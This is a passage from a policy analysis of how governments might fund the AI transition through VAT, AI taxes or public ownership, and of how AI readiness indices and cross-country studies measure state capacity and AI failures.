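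As income shifts from wages to capital, some economists favour taxing consumption. A value-added tax (VAT) applies where the customer lives, so it reaches a foreign AI company's sales wherever the company books its profits. VAT already raises about 7 per cent of GDP in Britain, but it takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, so Dynan and colleagues suggest exempting moderate amounts of spending. VAT is probably the most practical way for countries that import AI to tax it, because their tax offices already collect VAT.

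### Taxing AI itself

OpenAI has called on governments to tax automated labour and the returns from AI as payroll tax revenue shrinks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. Other proposals would tax computing power or each use of a model. These taxes are easier to understand than capital gains tax reform, and companies could not avoid them by moving profits to a subsidiary.

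It would also fall as heavily on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses as on a company that uses AI to dismiss its staff. CFG warns that AI taxes could slow adoption and cause disputes with foreign suppliers, a concern for governments that depend on American companies for access. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that existing taxes already reach much of the new wealth. Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because its data centres paid so much property tax.

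Some supporters want an AI tax because it would slow the technology and give society time to adjust. The tax is poorly targeted for that purpose, since it would affect a translation service as well as a dangerous training run. A tax on computing could still help oversight indirectly, because collecting it would require records of who uses how much computing power, which most governments do not have now.

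### Public ownership

Governments could also buy shares in companies, through a sovereign wealth fund or individual accounts for citizens. Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why this might work better than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling a public fund would be harder politically. Companies also work hard to reduce their tax bills but have no such reason to reduce what they pay their shareholders.

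A country without AI companies of its own can still own shares in foreign ones. Norway's oil fund, for example, owns shares in large American technology companies. The United Arab Emirates has gone further by investing directly in OpenAI through MGX, a state-backed fund.

The main difficulty is paying for the shares. A government that borrows at 4.5 per cent to buy them makes money only if they return more than that, and could lose heavily if it buys near the top of a boom. It would also profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. A finance ministry that relied on an AI company's dividends might be reluctant to let testers delay the company's next model. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht preferred to pay for the transition through corporate income tax rather than ownership stakes or taxes on AI use.

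### Whether to act early

CFG wants governments to adapt their tax systems early because they would have fewer options in a crisis. It fears that governments short of money would otherwise force companies to employ people for work that AI does better, which would protect payroll tax revenue for a while but make the companies uncompetitive. Leicht similarly argues that a country that keeps unemployment at 5 per cent by using employment law to prevent layoffs might face 15 per cent a year or two later, when the companies fail. CFG's own reviewers rated tax reform as hard to carry out and low in political feasibility.

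The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, replies that governments should not design taxes for extreme scenarios when there is no evidence yet of mass displacement. It prefers reforms that make sense whatever AI does. Both positions are compatible with closing routes for moving profits abroad, which would be worthwhile even if the labour share never fell. Doubling the corporate tax rate now, by contrast, would be a bet on one scenario. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, recommends starting small, with limited public share purchases and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs. Governments could expand these schemes quickly if needed.

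### The $500 billion test

One test of a country's fiscal room is whether it could pay its share of a frontier model built jointly by middle powers, which Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. The group would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, whose combined GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the annual cost of $125 billion would be about 0.4 per cent of their GDP. If each country paid in proportion to its economy, Britain would pay around £12 billion a year, or about 180 times the annual budget of its AI Security Institute. If it borrowed the full £48 billion at 4.5 per cent, it would pay about £2 billion a year in interest.

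This is affordable, though not easily. British borrowing has stayed at about 5 per cent of GDP and has to fall to around 2 per cent to stabilise the debt. A further 0.4 per cent of GDP would increase the required cut by more than a tenth. Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, reaching $900 billion after two years, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the group's GDP a year.

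In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that probably no treasury in the world would agree to pay its share. The project has no obvious customers, and Washington could obstruct it. It would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to export, and at the start it would need American coding agents. More fiscal room would not create customers or prevent American obstruction. For the group as a whole, American permission and political will are therefore more likely than money to be the binding constraint.

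Fiscal room matters much more for supporting people than for testing AI models. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, about 40 times the annual cost of the joint model. Even a far smaller scheme would compete with pensions and health care for revenue that AI might be reducing. AISI's annual budget of £66 million is about 0.002 per cent of British GDP. Only a government close to bankruptcy would be unable to afford such testing, although small programmes with few voters behind them are often the easiest to cut.

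## What comparisons across many countries show

The country cases so far mix state capacity with money, politics and luck, so it is hard to tell what mattered. Comparing many countries should help. If state capacity determines how well a country absorbs AI, countries with more of it should use AI more and have fewer failures than equally rich countries with less. Testing this requires measures of both capacity and results. Several organisations publish measures of capacity, usually under the name "AI readiness", but good measures of results are rare.

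### How the IMF builds its index

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 countries on how ready they were in 2023 to adopt AI rather than invent it. IMF staff took about 30 indicators from eight institutions and sorted them into four dimensions: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and links to the world economy, and regulation and ethics. The indicators include both hard data, such as broadband subscriptions, and opinions, such as answers to a World Economic Forum survey on how well the law adapts to digital businesses.

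The staff then put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

If the worst-connected country has no broadband subscriptions and the best-connected has 50 per 100 people, a country with 30 scores 0.6. If the best-connected country later reaches 60, the country with 30 drops to 0.5, even though its subscription rate has not changed.

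Finally, the staff average the indicators within each dimension and then average the four dimensions. Because the dimensions contain different numbers of indicators, the indicators have unequal weights. Digital infrastructure has ten, so each makes up 2.5 per cent of the total (a tenth of a quarter). Regulation and ethics has two or three, depending on how one counts them, so each makes up 8 to 12.5 per cent. The opinion survey about digital law therefore counts three to five times as much as broadband. The IMF also derived weights statistically from how the indicators move together, and got equivalent results. So the scores don't depend much on the weights, although the choice of indicators could still be wrong.

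INDIAai's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark and 0.77 for the United States. China came 31st with 0.63 and India 72nd with 0.49. The IMF advises against ranking countries by these scores because the index relies partly on opinions. The index gives no score to countries with too little data, so Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has none.

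### How Oxford Insights builds its index

The consultancy Oxford Insights scores 195 governments in its Government AI Readiness Index. The latest edition, for 2025 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), combines 69 indicators into 14 dimensions and then into six "pillars", each scored out of 100.

| Country | Overall rank | Policy capacity | AI infrastructure | Governance | Public sector adoption | Development and diffusion | Resilience |
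|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Britain | 3 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 92.3 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
| Germany | 6 | 84.5 | 73.3 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 66.2 | 73.4 |
| China | 8 | 92.5 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 49.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Denmark | 11 | 92.5 | 59.5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 58.9 | 90.0 |
| Ireland | 17 | 88.5 | 64.7 | 94.6 | 74.1 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 97.3 | 57.3 | 43.2 |
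| Brazil | 22 | 88.0 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 94.8 | 46.6 | 67.9 |
| Togo | 124 | 16.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 | 41.0 | 12.0 | 35.4 |

With equal weights for each pillar, Denmark would rank fifth overall, with an average of 80.0, and China twelfth, with 77.2. The actual ranks differ, and seem to give more weight to infrastructure and to development and diffusion, where China is far ahead. Someone who cared most about oversight could reasonably choose other weights and get a different order.

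The ranks are also unstable. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, partly because Oxford Insights changed its method. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one covers any way a government might use AI to benefit the public. Iida and colleagues think China probably deserves a still higher rank, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. The first version of the 2025 index, published that December, also contained wrong scores. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported China as 6th, South Korea as 8th and the Philippines as 49th. The corrected version, published a month later, ranked China 8th, South Korea 5th and the Philippines 43rd.

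### What the indices leave out

None of the IMF's indicators covers electricity, computing power, tax revenue or public debt. Oxford Insights counts computing power, but its pillars measure what a country has rather than how fast it can add more. Britain ranks seventh in the world on AI infrastructure, although its developers have waited up to eight years for a grid connection. Ireland scores higher than Denmark on the same pillar, even after stopping most new grid connections around Dublin for four years.

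Neither index measures whether a government can hire an engineer who could earn ten times as much elsewhere. The IMF counts science graduates, but a country can have many of them without any working in its ministries.

The "policy capacity" pillar seems to reward published plans, although its name sounds closest to state capacity. Egypt and Serbia score 100, Switzerland 39 and Togo 16, even though Togo built its emergency payment system in ten days. Ireland has the highest governance score of any country, and several other EU members come close. The AI Act helps all their scores, although most member states missed the deadline for naming the authorities that enforce it.

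The resilience pillar covers how governments manage the social and economic effects of AI and watch for new dangers. Kenya ranks 18th, ahead of Finland and Ireland. Kenya deserves some credit as the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it has far less money than Finland to support people who lose their jobs.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviews indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank and identifies a gap that matters more for oversight. Tran concludes that the indicators barely measure the ability to correct a system after someone finds a fault, or to leave a supplier without interrupting a service. A readiness score would not show that Britain's AISI can find faults but cannot order a company to fix them, or that users abroad lost access to Fable 5 in one evening.

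### Whether readiness predicts the use of AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark, 35 per cent in Sweden, 8 per cent in Poland and 5 per cent in Romania. Oxford Insights ranks Sweden 23rd and Poland 24th, even though Swedish firms were about four times as likely to use AI. Romania's rank of 57th is more consistent with its low share.

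Countries at the top of the readiness ranking do no better on AI use among individuals. Microsoft estimated, from the use of its own products, that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in late 2025, against 61 per cent in Singapore, 44 per cent in France and 28 per cent in the United States. The United States ranks first for readiness and the Emirates 19th. The exact percentages are uncertain because Microsoft has to adjust for people who use other companies' products, but the United States is too far behind for rounding to explain the gap.

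National income explains part of these differences. World Bank researchers find that rich countries dominate the top of the IMF index, though some countries do better than their economic structure would predict. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person used Claude about 0.7 per cent more per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income would use Claude about 1.6 times as much (2^0.7). Swedes earn roughly twice as much as Poles, so income would account for much less than the fourfold gap in AI use between their firms. This check is crude because it applies a result about one company's models to firms using any kind of AI. Income also does not explain why Americans use AI less than the French.

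Measures of governments' own use of AI also disagree. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* places Britain among the consistently strong performers, along with Estonia, France and South Korea. Oxford Insights gives Britain 68.9 for public sector adoption, below Bangladesh's 82.8. The OECD has no figures for Germany or the United States, which did not take part in its survey. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which surveyed 60 economies, finds that officials often use AI informally, for individual tasks and before there is any official guidance, so counting strategies and approved projects will miss much of that use.

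Increasing inputs does not always increase output, either. According to Tran, France had 30 per cent more researchers per person and 26 per cent more broadband subscriptions in 2023 than in 2013, but 11 per cent fewer patent applications per person and 16 per cent fewer scientific articles. Tran lists several innocent explanations, including changes in which journals the databases cover.

### One capacity behind several indices

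Readiness might still be a real property of countries that each index measures imperfectly. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues tested this in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (*Frontiers in Political Science*, July 2026) by comparing five measures across about 149 countries: the 2023 Oxford Insights index, the IMF index, a composite from Stanford University's AI Index, the United Nations' index of online government, and broadband subscriptions.

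The five agree closely. The Oxford scores correlate with the others at between 0.74 and 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, a statistic that runs up to 1 and shows how consistently a set of measures moves together. With five measures whose average correlation is *r*, it equals

5*r* / (1 + 4*r*),

so 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.73. A single underlying factor accounts for about 76 per cent of all the variation. The researchers call this factor a latent capacity, meaning one that nobody observes directly and that they infer from several indicators.

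A high alpha does not show what the common factor is. Height, arm length and shoe size would also have a high alpha because they all reflect body size, and here the common factor could largely be prosperity. Some of the agreement also arises because the measures overlap. The IMF takes at least seven of its indicators from United Nations data on online government, skills and internet access, the same three subjects the UN index covers. Broadband is one of the five measures and also part of the IMF's.

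Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues then asked whether readiness goes with better government. Countries with higher readiness scored much higher on the UN's online government index, even after allowing for income per person, population and region. This is their best evidence that readiness is more than wealth, but they acknowledge that part of the association arises because the two indices overlap. They also report 0.82 as both the standardised slope and the share of variation explained. In a regression with one predictor, the share should be the square of the slope, about 0.67, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

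The association disappeared when countries were followed over time. Across about 495 yearly observations from 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, there was almost no relationship between a rise in a country's readiness and a later improvement in its online government. Comparing countries up to three years before and after they adopted their first national AI strategy also showed no clear change.

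Three years is a short time for a strategy to improve a public service. The UN also updates its index only every two years, and the researchers reused the old value for the years in between, which makes real improvements harder to detect. Still, the result doesn't support indices that reward a government for publishing a strategy.

The researchers conclude that readiness identifies countries that could influence AI rules in future. They point out that all 15 founders of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, came from the upper tiers of readiness. But rich democracies founded many such forums long before AI, so membership is weak evidence that readiness brings influence. The researchers call the link between readiness and membership an association, and leave actual influence to later work.

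### Whether capable states hide AI failures

*The Chancellor Trap* (February 2026), by Xuechen Niu of Northern Arizona University, raises the opposite concern, that good administration makes failures harder to see. The name comes from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but officials controlled which documents reached them and drafted the replies. Niu argues that AI systems that select, summarise and draft could give the same hidden power to whoever runs them.

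The statistical part covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures failures with the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported cases of harm or controversy involving AI. The main outcome is whether the database lists any incident for a country in a given year. Niu measures capacity with the country's previous-year score, from 0 to 1, on the online public services part of the UN index. Using the previous year's score leaves 80 observations.

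The analysis uses country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time. If Germany always has fewer recorded incidents than Britain because the database's volunteers read more English than German, that lasting difference does not affect the results. The comparison for Germany is only whether incidents became more or less likely there as its online services changed.

The estimate is −1.004, so a rise of 0.1 in a country's online services score goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the next year. With only ten countries, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A second statistical model gives a firmer result, but it can use only the six countries that had both years with incidents and years without.

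Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per million people. The paper describes this as a test of country-years with at least one incident, but the table reports all 80 observations, which must include country-years with none. If better services made incidents less likely to occur, the average rate should also have fallen. The null result is therefore in some tension with the main finding, though both estimates are too imprecise to contradict each other.

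Niu cites two scandals in highly digitised countries to support the idea that smooth administrations settle problems before outsiders hear of them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it, and the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In both cases, harm built up for years before governments admitted it. The scandals show that serious harm can exist where few problems are reported, but because both came to light, they cannot show how often this happens.

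Capable administrations might instead prevent failures. Niu takes this possibility seriously and accepts that the data cannot rule it out. Suppose one country has 100 AI failures a year and 2 per cent become public, while another has 20 and 10 per cent become public. Each would have two recorded incidents, although the first had five times as many failures.

There are also more mundane explanations. Many incidents in the database involve private products such as chatbots and self-driving cars, and a government with good online services has no obvious way to keep those out of the news. AI use jumped after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the model allows only for a steady yearly trend, so the estimated link between online services and incidents may partly reflect that jump. The UN also revises its questionnaire and scores countries relative to one another, so a country's score can fall without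 its services getting worse. The hypothesis that capable states hide failures is worth taking seriously, particularly for governments' own use of AI, but this evidence for it is weak.

### Why these studies cannot show cause

Ten countries are too few to separate the effect of online services from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Studies of oversight would have even fewer countries to compare, because only a handful of governments test frontier models. Britain, the United States and the EU have set up offices to do this, but the offices differ in staff, pay, legal powers and access to models, so any of these could explain a difference in their results.

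Causation may also run in the opposite direction. A scandal could lead a government to withdraw an online service, so poor services would be correlated with recorded incidents even if they had not caused the incidents. Using the previous year's score only partly solves this problem, since a controversy can last for years. A country with a large AI industry also earns tax revenue that pays for better digital government, so AI use could increase readiness as well as result from it.

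The largest obstacle to comparing countries is the lack of an agreed measure of safety. Incident counts depend on what journalists report. The number of models tested measures effort rather than results, since a government could test every model and still miss the dangerous one. For rare disasters the problem may be impossible to solve, because countries that manage the risk well and countries that have been lucky will have the same record for a long time.

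### Data that would help

Governments could collect better data on state capacity quite cheaply. Grid operators could publish the median time between applying for a connection and first receiving power, for sites above a set size. Ministries could report how many technical specialists they employ, how long each post stays empty and how the pay compares with private offers. Benefit agencies could report how many eligible people they reach and how fast.

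Measuring failures takes more work. Independent auditors could draw a random sample of AI-assisted decisions from the same kind of service, such as benefit claims, in several countries, then count the errors and check how many had become public. In the invented example above, the audit would find the first country's failure rate, which does not appear in the public record. For frontier models, testing offices could publish how many models they received before release, how many serious faults they found, and how many of those the companies had fixed six months later, without describing the faults.

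Researchers could also get more cases by comparing places within one country, where national law and income differ less. American states run their own unemployment systems and set many of the terms for data centres, so the United States provides 50 cases instead of one. The fall in requests after Ohio set stricter terms for data centres would be much stronger evidence if researchers compared Ohio with neighbouring states that kept their old rules.
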